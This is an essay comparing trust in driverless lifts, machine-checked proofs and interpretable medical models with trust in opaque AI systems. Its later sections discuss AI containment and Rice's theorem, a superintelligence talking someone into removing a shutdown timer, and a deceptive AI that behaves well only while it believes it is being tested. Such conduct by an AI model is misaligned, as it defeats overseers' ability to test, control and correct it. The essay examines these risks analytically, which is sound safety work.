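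Henn's expert was Lee Gray, an architectural historian whose own articles put much more weight on engineering. His *Elevator World* series for the lift trade, *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, starts with an 1886 patent for a lift whose user had to hold down a button for the whole journey. By 1891 another inventor had designed a car with a button for each floor. The resulting lifts suited private houses and small blocks of flats. Gray explains that riders had to open and close the doors themselves, and that the car answered only one call at a time, so everyone else had to wait. It could stop level with a floor only if it travelled slowly.

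A busy office building could not have relied on such a machine. Automatic levelling came in the early 1920s. In 1925 engineers at Otis, the lift manufacturer, applied to patent a system that registered every call and collected all the passengers going the same way. Passengers still worked the doors by hand, perhaps because the powered doors of the time were not safe enough without an operator. In *The Evolution of Elevators*, Nichols, an Otis engineer, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, in an office building in Dallas, evidently not counting the small lifts of the 1890s. So large offices had no suitable driverless lift to refuse for most of the fifty years in the popular story.

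The strike is also less clearly a turning point than Henn suggests. Freeman (2021), in *Working Class New York*, describes a walkout by 15,000 operators, doormen, porters and other building workers that began on 24 September 1945. More than one and a half million people missed work. Many could not or would not climb dozens of flights of stairs, but others, including a quarter of a million garment workers, were honouring the picket lines. Henn puts the lost taxes at $100 million, but Freeman gives that figure as the estimated loss to the whole economy and says federal tax collections fell by $8 million a day.

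An arbitrator settled the dispute on terms that favoured the strikers. The union's history, 32BJ SEIU's *Our History*, says the dispute ended with a ten-year peace agreement, which should have made owners less worried about another strike. Owners already had a financial reason to automate. In 1927 an Otis representative calculated that operators for two lifts running day and night cost about $4,000 a year. The strike may have strengthened that motive, but there is little evidence that it caused the change. New York had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 by 1963, according to a union president's figures in a 1963 news report reposted by Real Time 1960s.

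### What made lifts safer and what calmed the riders

Early riders had good reason to be nervous. Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920 Statistics* cites a pamphlet that counted 401 deaths from passenger and freight lifts in and around Chicago between December 1904 and March 1916. Operators could not always prevent accidents. Gray told Henn about passengers who jumped for a departing car, tripped, and lay half in and half out of it before the operator could stop.

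The most important remedy was the door interlock, which prevents a lift from moving while its doors are open and prevents the doors from opening when the car is not there. The US Bureau of Standards concluded from a survey that well-designed interlocks might prevent 73.8 per cent of fatal lift accidents.

Removing the operator created a new problem, because operators also kept the doors from closing on people. Elevator World's *Door Reversal Devices* describes devices that did this instead. In the early 1930s Westinghouse, another manufacturer, projected light beams across the entrance, and the doors reopened if someone broke a beam. In the 1950s Otis put an electrostatic field along the door's edge, and the door reversed when a person came within four inches. Without an operator, passengers also tended to crowd into the car, so the American safety code of 1955 required passenger lifts to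 cope with a 25 per cent overload, according to ASME's *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights*. These measures protected riders whether or not they knew about them.

In 1954 Westinghouse installed its recorded "Phantom Voice" in one of ten automatic lifts in a new New York office building. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes The New Yorker, which called the voice a temporary aid to winning acceptance for lifts that "the public remains leery of". The magazine added that owners of new automatic lifts would keep operators in them until tenants were brave enough to push the buttons themselves. So riders' distrust did delay the change to driverless lifts, though by years rather than half a century. The voice gave some practical instructions, such as to press a floor button or let go of the door, but one of its standard messages, "Be calm; a protective device is now in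 operation", could only reassure riders.

The stop button, which Henn calls the biggest calming device ever invented, also had a practical use. An 1894 design already had one in the car. In Otis's 1925 design for lifts with an operator, a safety switch cut the power to the main motor and applied the brakes. The same engineers kept a safety switch when they simplified the panel for passengers. The emergency telephone, or in some cars a loudspeaker link to an engineer, gave trapped passengers some comfort and a way to get help.

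Pressure mats, which kept a lift's doors open as long as someone stood on them, served mainly to reassure passengers. In 1956 a construction supervisor at a lift company recommended them because people were still frightened when doors with electronic sensors began to close, even though those doors already reopened without hitting anyone.

People were therefore right to accept the driverless lift, but their acceptance did not make it safe. The advertisements showing children pressing the buttons and a grandmother riding in the car would have been just as reassuring if the lift had lacked interlocks. The public's familiarity with chatbots is equally weak evidence that the models behind them are safe.

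### The argument from past false alarms

Applied to AI, the history becomes an inductive argument:

1. People have often feared unfamiliar machines.
2. Those fears turned out to be false alarms.
3. People now fear AI systems that nobody can read.
4. So this is probably a false alarm too.

Versions of this argument are common. The driverless-car company Waymo includes driverless metros and cruise control in its *Examples of automation that raised eyebrows before becoming mainstream*. The American technology think tank ITIF makes the argument about jobs in *False Alarmism* (2017). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee, according to algon33's *The Doomers Were Right*.

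The argument has some merit, because fear of the unfamiliar is a poor guide to danger. In 1953 the lift engineer Charles Lerch wrote in a patent application that automatic lifts were "substantially safer" than manual ones, since the doors and the levelling no longer depended on "fallible human judgment". Lerch had an invention to sell, but if the claim was true, passengers who insisted on an operator were choosing the more dangerous ride. *Elevators* (2000), a radio commentary, reports about fifteen deaths in 45 billion passenger trips a year, and cites insurers who rate lifts as five times less hazardous than stairs, which few people fear.

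Even specialists can be too cautious. Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor with decades of experience, wrote in a 1950 patent application that lifts without operators were "not practical" in busy office buildings. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes his alternative, in which operators would watch the cars on closed-circuit television and send them to the right floors from a console.

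Caution also has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. ITIF argues that the biggest economic problem for rich countries is too little labour-market turnover, and therefore too little productivity growth. If AI could speed up medicine or prevent accidents, delaying it would harm real people too, although nobody can name them in advance.

The second premise is the faulty one. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander criticizes the coffee argument, considering several readings of it. If the argument is meant to prove that an alarm can be wrong, it adds little, because nobody disputes that. It may instead be meant to remind readers of many other panics that came to nothing. But people compile lists of such panics by looking for fears that now seem silly, and they leave out the fears that came true, such as those about steam boilers, asbestos and leaded petrol. Such lists are therefore almost useless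 for estimating how often alarms are false.

Some of the fears about automatic lifts were justified. In 1953 a Chicago operators' union campaigned against them, warning that its members would lose their jobs and tenants would lose protection from crime, according to a story reprinted by Pessimists Archive, a collection of old fears about new technology. The union was right about the jobs. The economist James Bessen found that, of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, automation had since eliminated only the lift operator, according to the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017). Operators in Philadelphia had underestimated the threat, telling a newspaper in December 1952 that it would be "many, many years" before automatic lifts replaced them. The warning about crime is harder to judge. By 1963 some women in New York were refusing to board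 empty cars, but no police figures showed a rise in crime.

In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety*, Malcolm and Simone Collins compare doomsday predictions that proved accurate with those that did not, and look for what set the false ones apart. They think fears about AI may be misplaced. Their method is better than counting false alarms, but it works only if fears about AI resemble the false predictions in the ways that matter.

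The size of the possible loss also matters. A precaution that would prevent the loss is worth taking when pL is greater than C, where p is the chance that the alarm is right, L is the loss and C is the cost of the precaution. If, for illustration, nineteen out of twenty alarms are false, then p is one in twenty, and the precaution is worth taking when the loss is more than twenty times its cost. Most warnings about lifts and stockings concerned injuries or livelihoods, whereas some warnings about AI concern everyone's death. A warning of human extinction could also never be recorded as correct, because nobody would be left to record it. But a large enough L would justify almost any precaution against almost any fear, so those who raise the alarm still have to give reasons for their estimate of p.

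### Users who do not understand and makers who do not

The most important difference between lifts and AI is that engineers knew exactly how lifts worked, though a passenger in 1950 might have had no idea how an empty car found the eighth floor. In the Otis system of the 1920s, which Elevator World describes from the patents, two steel tapes ran from the car to wheels at the top of the shaft. As the car moved, one tape wound up and the other unwound. The wheels turned a long screw, which carried a switch past a row of contacts, one for each floor. When the switch reached the right contact, the car stopped. An inspector could follow every step, and an engineer could work out what would happen if a tape broke.

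The passengers could therefore rely on other people's understanding of the lift. Most people treat lifts, aircraft and medicines this way, which is usually sensible. Users of a language model know about as little, but its developers cannot trace the steps either. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies do not have "any idea of the capabilities" of the models they train, and that traditional software is much easier to inspect, test and debug. The first claim is too strong for today's developers, who test their models at length before release. But their tests mostly show what a model did in the situations they tried, whereas the lift engineers also knew why the car stopped where it did.

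The alarm about AI also comes from different people. Riders who walked out of a driverless lift knew less about it than its makers did, but Wiener, who warned about learning machines, was a founder of the field, and some of the people who worry most about AI today build it. Shirley's mistake shows that experts can be wrong, but comparing these experts to nervous customers does not refute their concerns.

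Passengers could trust the lift's recorded message that an automatic protective device had stopped the car, because engineers had wired the message to that device. Before a company could give users of a language model an equally trustworthy message about what is happening inside the model, it would have to find out which internal events should trigger the message.

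## Proofs that are checked before anyone understands them

Lift passengers could rely on engineers who knew how the lift worked, but mathematicians have accepted proofs that nobody has read from beginning to end. They have done so since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. By late 2026, AI systems were producing hundreds of such proofs. People can therefore sometimes trust something without reading it, but mathematicians trust these proofs under conditions that no AI company can yet meet for the claim that its model is safe.

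### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Francis Guthrie posed this as a puzzle in 1852, and Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but nobody spotted the mistake in it for ten years (Gonthier 2008, *Formal Proof*). Any mathematician could have read Kempe's argument, but that did not make it reliable.

Kempe's starting point was sound. He considered the smallest map that would need five colours, if any did. If a map has N corners, E borders and F regions, Euler's formula gives N − E + F = 2. When exactly three borders meet at each corner, 3N = 2E, and the average number of borders per region is 6 − 12/F. That is less than six, so at least one region has five neighbours or fewer. Kempe tried to show that you could always erase a border or two of that region, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then restore the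 region by swapping some colours. This works for a region with up to four neighbours, but can fail with five.

Later mathematicians replaced the five-sided region with a long list of larger clusters of regions. They had to prove that every map contains at least one of these clusters and that each cluster is "reducible", meaning that you can always turn a four-colouring of some smaller map into a four-colouring of the map containing the cluster. If any map needed five colours, the smallest such map would contain one of the clusters. Every smaller map can be four-coloured, so this one could be too, which is a contradiction. Therefore no map needs five colours.

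The second part had too many cases for people to work through. Cook's *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* puts the number of clusters in 1976 at 1,834, and the blog post *the four color theorem* (2009) puts the computing time at over 1,200 hours. Four other mathematicians published a simpler proof in the 1990s, but it still needed 633 clusters, the largest of which involved about 20 million cases each.

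The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that no mathematician could survey the proof, meaning go through all of it and see that each step was right. He objected that mathematicians were now accepting part of a proof because a machine had run reliably, which is the kind of evidence a physicist gets from an experiment. He did not argue that the theorem was false. Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that surveying is only a way of checking a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. If Teller was right, a better way of checking could replace surveying.

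### What a proof checker does

At the time there was no better way. You could run the program again, but Gonthier, then a researcher at Microsoft, points out that the most common cause of a "computer" error is a programmer's error, which would recur on every run. Gonthier decided to prove that the program itself was correct, and showed that this was feasible by formalising part of the code from the 1990s proof. But the proof relied on a description of what the code was supposed to do, and that description also had to be checked. The only way to do so was to formalise the whole theorem, which Gonthier finished in 2005.

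A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic, so an author cannot skip a step by calling it obvious. One rule, for example, lets you write down B once you have both A and "A implies B". In Coq, the checker that Gonthier used, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof is then much like the routine check that a program never adds a number to a word.

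Gonthier wrote a program that tests whether a cluster is reducible and proved that whenever the program answers "true", the cluster is reducible. Coq then ran the program on the clusters, so nobody had to write out the millions of cases. The people who accept the result have not seen the cases, but they have a proof that the program handles them correctly.

People still have to trust the checker. Designers therefore put the rules of logic into a small core, called the kernel, and every proof has to pass through it. According to *How to Trust A Mathematical Proof*, the kernel of one checker, HOL Light, has fewer than 500 lines, which is few enough for people to check by hand. If the kernel is sound, it does not matter how long a proof is or whether a person or a machine wrote it.

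People also have to read the statement of the theorem, because a checker cannot test whether it says what its users meant to prove. In *The Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier estimates that the other 99.8 per cent of the work is self-checking. But people also have to understand the definitions the statement uses. Gonthier's first version looked simple, yet a sceptic would have had to read some 5,000 lines of technical definitions to be sure what it meant. He therefore proved a second version, which rested on about 40 lines of elementary topology and about 100 lines describing the real numbers. Tymoczko had wanted people to survey the whole proof, but with a checker they only have to survey the statement and its definitions, which can be kept short enough to read.

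### AI-written proofs in 2026

Most mathematicians who use a proof checker now use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives Mathlib, a library of verified mathematics, as the main reason for choosing Lean.

The most famous AI-written proof of the year concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the motion can break down in a finite time. According to OpenAI, as reported on Simon Willison's weblog, the search took about 88 hours, and its AI agents exchanged 2.7 million messages about this problem. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) attributes mathematicians' confidence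 in the result to the Lean check, which doesn't require anyone to read the messages.

Even when a proof has been checked, people need to read the statement it proves. OpenAI proved that a fluid can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it. The official description of the prize problem allows for such a force, but the theorem doesn't show whether a fluid can break down without one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published documents made a narrower claim than the first announcement.

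Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who runs the blog Xena, shows how easy it is to misstate a theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version that looks right and that Lean accepts as meaningful. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and Lean would never accept a proof of it. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because someone could prove it and announce a proof of the theorem they meant to state.

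Long definitions make such mistakes harder to find. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them. This is reasonable evidence, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, but it is weaker than the evidence that the proof is correct.

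In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always did, and Lean checked the code correctly, but readers who took the presence of Lean code as a guarantee of the main theorem would have been mistaken. OpenAI later withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, over a sign error.

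Someone also has to run the check. Xena's *FLT* (2026) describes how an Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a project Buzzard had been working on for years by another route. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the result, which was 13 million lines long, but his computer ran out of memory. He would not vouch for the proof until it passed on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him. Kernels can have faults too, and in 2026 Lean's developers had to explain one that affected the kernel's soundness, meaning its ability to reject false theorems.

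### When a correct proof is not enough

Mathematicians want more from a proof than assurance that its conclusion is true. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is optimistic about AI but warns that formalising everything as fast as possible is likely to do lasting damage to mathematics if done badly.

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now require authors to show that they understand their papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* states that people can use AI tools to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it, and that they would then be unable to answer basic questions after a talk. Every paper for the 2027 conference therefore needs a video in which an author explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* asks for 20 to 30 minutes with the author visible.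 AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

The rule is partly about the number of submissions. STOC lists 1,665, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. The rule also separates whether a proof is correct from whether its author understands it. When people wrote every proof themselves, someone who had a correct proof usually understood it. Now a checker can confirm that a theorem is true while the author has no idea why. The organisers test for understanding separately because the people at the conference have to build on the result.

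For safety, a machine-checked proof would often be enough, even if nobody could explain it. A hospital, for example, would use an AI model with a proof that the model could not harm a patient.

### Why there is no checker for "this AI is safe"

A computer can easily check each step of a language model's arithmetic, but a proof of safety also needs an exact statement to prove. "Four colours suffice" has an exact meaning, but nobody has written an exact definition of "safe" that covers everything a model might do to people, companies and computer networks. Wiener's warning about purposes also applies here, because a flawless proof of the wrong safety statement would not protect anyone.

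Narrower statements are possible. Engineers can prove that a separate program blocks every command to delete a file, whatever the model asks for, and researchers have proved bounds on a small network's accuracy. Some people argue, however, that a mathematical theorem rules out any general safety check. Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about what programs do rather than how someone has written them. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others do not, no single method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that behaviour. Take the behaviour "deletes the user's files":

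1. Suppose that a program called Judge can examine any program and always work out whether it will ever delete the files.
2. Take any program P. Write a new program, Q, that first runs P in a sealed simulation, where P cannot touch the files. If P ever finishes, Q deletes the files.
3. Q deletes the files exactly when P finishes, so Judge's answer about Q also settles whether P finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can settle this for every program. If one existed, you could write a program that applied the method to itself and then did the opposite of whatever it predicted.
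5. So Judge cannot exist.

The argument is valid, but it rules out only a method that works for every program, not a proof about a particular one. It is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never delete a file. Gonthier proved something much harder about the program that tested the clusters. Similarly, no method can decide every mathematical statement, yet people still prove individual theorems. This limit does not affect a proof checker, because it does not have to find the proof.

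A cautious safety checker could use the same approach, approving a program only if it came with a valid proof of safety. It would reject some harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one if the statement being proved correctly defined safety.

Rice's theorem also assumes programs with unlimited time and memory. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic to choose its next word, so in principle you could try every possible input. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text has 10^5000 different inputs that are 1,000 pieces long. For a single answer, the obstacle is the number of inputs rather than a limit of logic. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to the case Rice described.

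Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to future AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). They imagined a containment program that decides whether another program will harm humans and stops it if so. They constructed a program that runs an arbitrary calculation and harms humans if the calculation finishes. A containment program that always judged such cases correctly would solve Turing's problem, so it cannot exist. Assuming that a superintelligence could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, they concluded that total containment is impossible in principle.

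Their title claims more than their proof supports. They showed that no guard can correctly predict, for every possible program, whether it will do harm. But a guard can prevent harm without predicting it. If a program would do harm only after its first hour, a timer that cuts the power at that point will stop it in time, even if it is the program they constructed. An operator can also refuse to run any program that hasn't been proved safe. These measures make the system less useful, and a superintelligence might talk someone into removing the timer. That is a serious worry, but it is about people and engineering, and the theorem has no bearing on it.

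### Systems that can be predicted only by running them

In *The limited upside of interpretability*, Peter Park makes an argument that does concern particular systems. The argument starts from computational irreducibility. An astronomer can use a formula to calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through the steps in between. An irreducible system has no such shortcut, so the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. Park cites ecologists who think many ecosystems are like this. They can often explain afterwards how an invasive species spread, but those explanations do not let them predict the next invasion.

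Park thinks an advanced AI acting in the world will plausibly be irreducible too. If so, even researchers who trace its internal mechanisms in detail will have no more efficient way to predict its behaviour than running it. Access to every weight would speed up the work somewhat but would not provide a shortcut. Park cites as a warning the Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate a brain from the bottom up at a cost of $1.6 billion and made little progress towards a predictive model.

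The example is weaker than Park suggests. In the newspaper report Park quotes, the neuroscientists who boycotted the project complained that the large simulation was premature and that managers had sidelined researchers who studied thought and behaviour. Those problems could have made the project fail whether or not brains are irreducible. Park also does not prove that any AI system is irreducible.

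Park concedes that simplified models, like those physicists use for gases, can still give reliable predictions of limited scope. Park therefore prefers simple safety plans, such as restricting the actions an AI can take, and experiments under strict containment, like those in laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

Erik Jenner built on that concession in a reply to Park. Jenner agreed that nobody will predict in detail what an advanced AI will do without running it, but thought that examining its internals in detail might let people make a simple and important prediction with little effort. Someone who roughly knew how AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, worked could predict that it would win, though not which moves it would play. Researchers might also find a part of an AI that seems to check whether the AI is still in a test environment. If they altered the result of that check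 and the AI began to scam people, they would have learned something vital without predicting any specific action. Jenner called this picture unrealistically optimistic, but saw nothing in Park's argument that ruled it out.

Jenner also questioned whether experiments could replace such work. A deceptive AI might behave well in every test and do harm only when it had a real opportunity, so people would have to fool it into thinking it had one. Another participant objected that some harm may come from the way an AI interacts with the rest of the world, and researchers would not find that by looking only at the AI.

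Jenner is right that irreducibility does not make every prediction require a lot of computation. But even a simple yes-or-no question can be hard to answer. Turing showed that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. So researchers have to show, for each safety question they care about, that their method can answer it for the system they are studying.

### Learning from the system afterwards

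AlphaZero also provides evidence about whether people can later understand what they could not read at first. It learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to teach four of the world's top grandmasters some of what AlphaZero had learned.

The researchers looked for concepts in AlphaZero's activations, each represented as a weighted combination of a small number of them. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI, which showed that it carried useful information, and if it fit AlphaZero's games better than human ones, which suggested that people did not already know it. The grandmasters first tried to solve chess positions to set a baseline. They then studied positions that illustrated the concepts, together with AlphaZero's play, but were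 given no explanation in words. All four did better on new positions than they had at baseline.

Four players is a very small sample, and practice with that kind of puzzle may account for part of the improvement. The players had a fixed amount of time, so they may have learned less than they could have. The method also finds only concepts that AlphaZero stores in this simple form. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises a book excerpt, adds that the players' comments suggested they grasped some of the ideas behind the moves, though it is hard to judge how completely. Still, strong players apparently learned something new from a network that nobody can fully explain.

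The same excerpt says that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. It quotes Mario Krenn, a Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics and expects computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists cannot understand. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because the whole goal of physics is to understand things from first principles. Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* already reports something like this, an AI that found a better design for a gravitational-wave detector, although nobody understands why the design works. Physicists can still calculate how well such a detector should perform, because they know the physics of its parts. They could build it with some confidence but learn little from its design.

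Krenn thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into pieces that people can manage. Something like this happened with the four-colour theorem. Coq cannot check a vague step, so Gonthier had to work out exactly why each step held, and in doing so he found what seems to be a new definition of a flat map and an argument simpler than the one it replaced. But that understanding is still incomplete. Thomas, one of the four mathematicians behind the simpler proof, wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* in the 1990s that the result was "not yet fully understood". According to Cook, fifty years after Appel and Haken's proof, everyone accepts that the theorem is true, but there is still no proof that a person can read to see why four colours are enough.

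## Medical models that doctors cannot read

A hospital cannot get proof that an AI model is safe, so it has to rely on tests, explanations or both. In the mid-1990s, researchers decided against trying a neural network they could not read on patients with pneumonia, even though it was the most accurate model they had.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. The researchers trained several kinds of model on the records of past patients. On one set of records, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, while logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted factors, had an AUC of 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to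 a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Another model was a list of if-then rules, which was less accurate but which people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, yet the rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Asthmatic patients also tend to seek help sooner, as Caruana (2017) notes in slides for a talk. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

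The researchers were sure that the neural network had picked up the same pattern. They knew ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthma entry. But they worried because they could not find out what else needed repair. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive extra care, and the network might then have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. So they chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

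The warning came from a weaker model that had learned from the same kind of records, and nobody had read the network itself. The researchers therefore understood only a flaw in the data. That was enough for them to decide not to use the network, but they did not know how many other flaws there were.

### A model made of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used a generalized additive model, which gives every fact its own curve. The age curve, for instance, shows how many points of risk a patient gets for being 50 or 85. The model can also include a few pairs of facts that matter in combination. It adds everything up:

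score = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here b is a starting value, each fᵢ is the curve for one fact, and each fᵢⱼ is the heat map for a pair of facts. The probability of death is 1/(1 + e^−score). A patient with a score of −2.2 has a risk of about 10 per cent, which is close to the average. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises that patient's risk to about 23 per cent or more.

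Readability did not make the model less accurate. The table gives AUC for the pneumonia patients and for a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
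| Curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The comparison does not include the neural network from the 1990s. That network had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these patients, which would put it roughly level with the best readable model.

The asthma error was visible at once, as a curve that went down where it should have gone up. The curves also revealed two errors that the earlier project had missed. The model treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier or more intensive treatment. The heart-rate curve looked odd because whoever compiled the records had entered normal rates as zero, which left no recorded rates between 40 and 120. A doctor could delete a misleading curve or redraw it by hand.

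A later summary of this work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the old network had probably also learned the errors about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time, because the list of rules that had exposed one error contained no rule about either. So the researchers had been right to suspect further errors.

Readable models also have limits. The model that predicted which patients would return to the hospital used 3,956 facts about each patient and had more than 4,000 terms. Nobody will study that many curves, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients. The curves also describe correlations, and if someone removes one fact and retrains the model, the other curves shift. If asthma were removed, for example, the curve for a related fact such as wheezing might show the same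 pattern. A doctor has to supply the right curve for asthma because the records contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Caruana's curves are the model itself. A more common practice is to build a model that nobody can read and then use a second program to explain its outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not rely on this practice where lives or liberty are at stake. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has a short argument for why such explanations must be wrong:

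1. An explanation of this kind is a separate, simpler model that imitates the original.
2. If it matched the original in every case, people could discard the original and use the explanation.
3. So wherever people still need the original, the explanation must be wrong about it in some cases.

An explanation that agrees with the original model 90 per cent of the time is wrong one time in ten, and the user does not know when. Even perfect agreement would not prove that the two reach their answers in the same way. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS, a commercial program American courts use to predict reoffending. The simple model relied on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

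The usual way to explain an image model's output is a heat map, also called a saliency map. It marks the parts of a picture that most affected the output, but does not show how the model used them. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two such maps, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and the maps look almost the same.

Rudin would rather have a readable model from the start. A program called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, and produced a complete model for predicting arrest within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the same data it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

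(share of cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, another rule must lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Short models are also easier to fill in correctly. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73 per cent chance of having at least one error.

Rudin suggests a law under which nobody could use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model existed.

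The argument that explanations must be wrong is valid, but it does not show where they are wrong, and an explanation may still be right about the question a doctor is asking. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximation can improve users' working knowledge of a system. The claim about accuracy is more important, because it removes the main excuse for using a black box. Caruana's results support that claim for records made up of meaningful facts. Rudin concedes that deep neural networks have a large advantage with images, though she thinks designers can make those networks partly readable too. The proposed law would not affect today's language models, because nobody has a readable model that can do the same work.

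### The reply from aspirin

The philosopher Alex London replies that medicine has never required this kind of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, but how it works is still uncertain. Doctors' own judgements are often opaque too. When they adjust a treatment for an elderly patient with several illnesses, they may be unable to say exactly what they relied on.

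London adds that treatments based on plausible explanations have killed people. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped it early because more of the people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying. When knowledge of causes is this incomplete, London would trust careful testing over a plausible explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because the lost accuracy leads to missed diagnoses.

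London also has an answer to the asthma case. He argues that the model had correctly learned to predict the risk of death for patients who get the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who gets the care. Caruana largely agrees. Slides by Caruana (2022) describe the unrepaired model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. The two differ on how people should find out that a model is unfit for a purpose. London wants them to consider what the data can support and then test the model for that exact use, and Caruana wants them to look inside the model as well.

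### What a trial establishes

A randomised trial assigns patients to two groups by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in the treatment. The estimated effect is the average outcome in one group minus the average outcome in the other. Doctors could trust aspirin without knowing how it worked because this calculation does not involve the mechanism. But a trial's result is evidence about the treatment as it was given, in the kind of patient who took part.

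Measuring a model's accuracy on stored records is a much weaker test, and it would not have caught the asthma error. The patients in the test records had received the same intensive care as those in the training records, so a model gained accuracy by ranking asthmatic patients as low-risk. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit could have exposed the error, but only by letting asthmatic patients come to harm. Even then, the researchers might have missed it. Suppose, for illustration, that one patient in fifty has asthma and that sending these patients home raises their risk of death by ten percentage points. The overall death rate would rise by only 0.2 points, and a small improvement among the other patients would hide that. The researchers would have needed a reason to look at asthmatic patients separately, and reading the model's rule gave them one before anyone was hurt.

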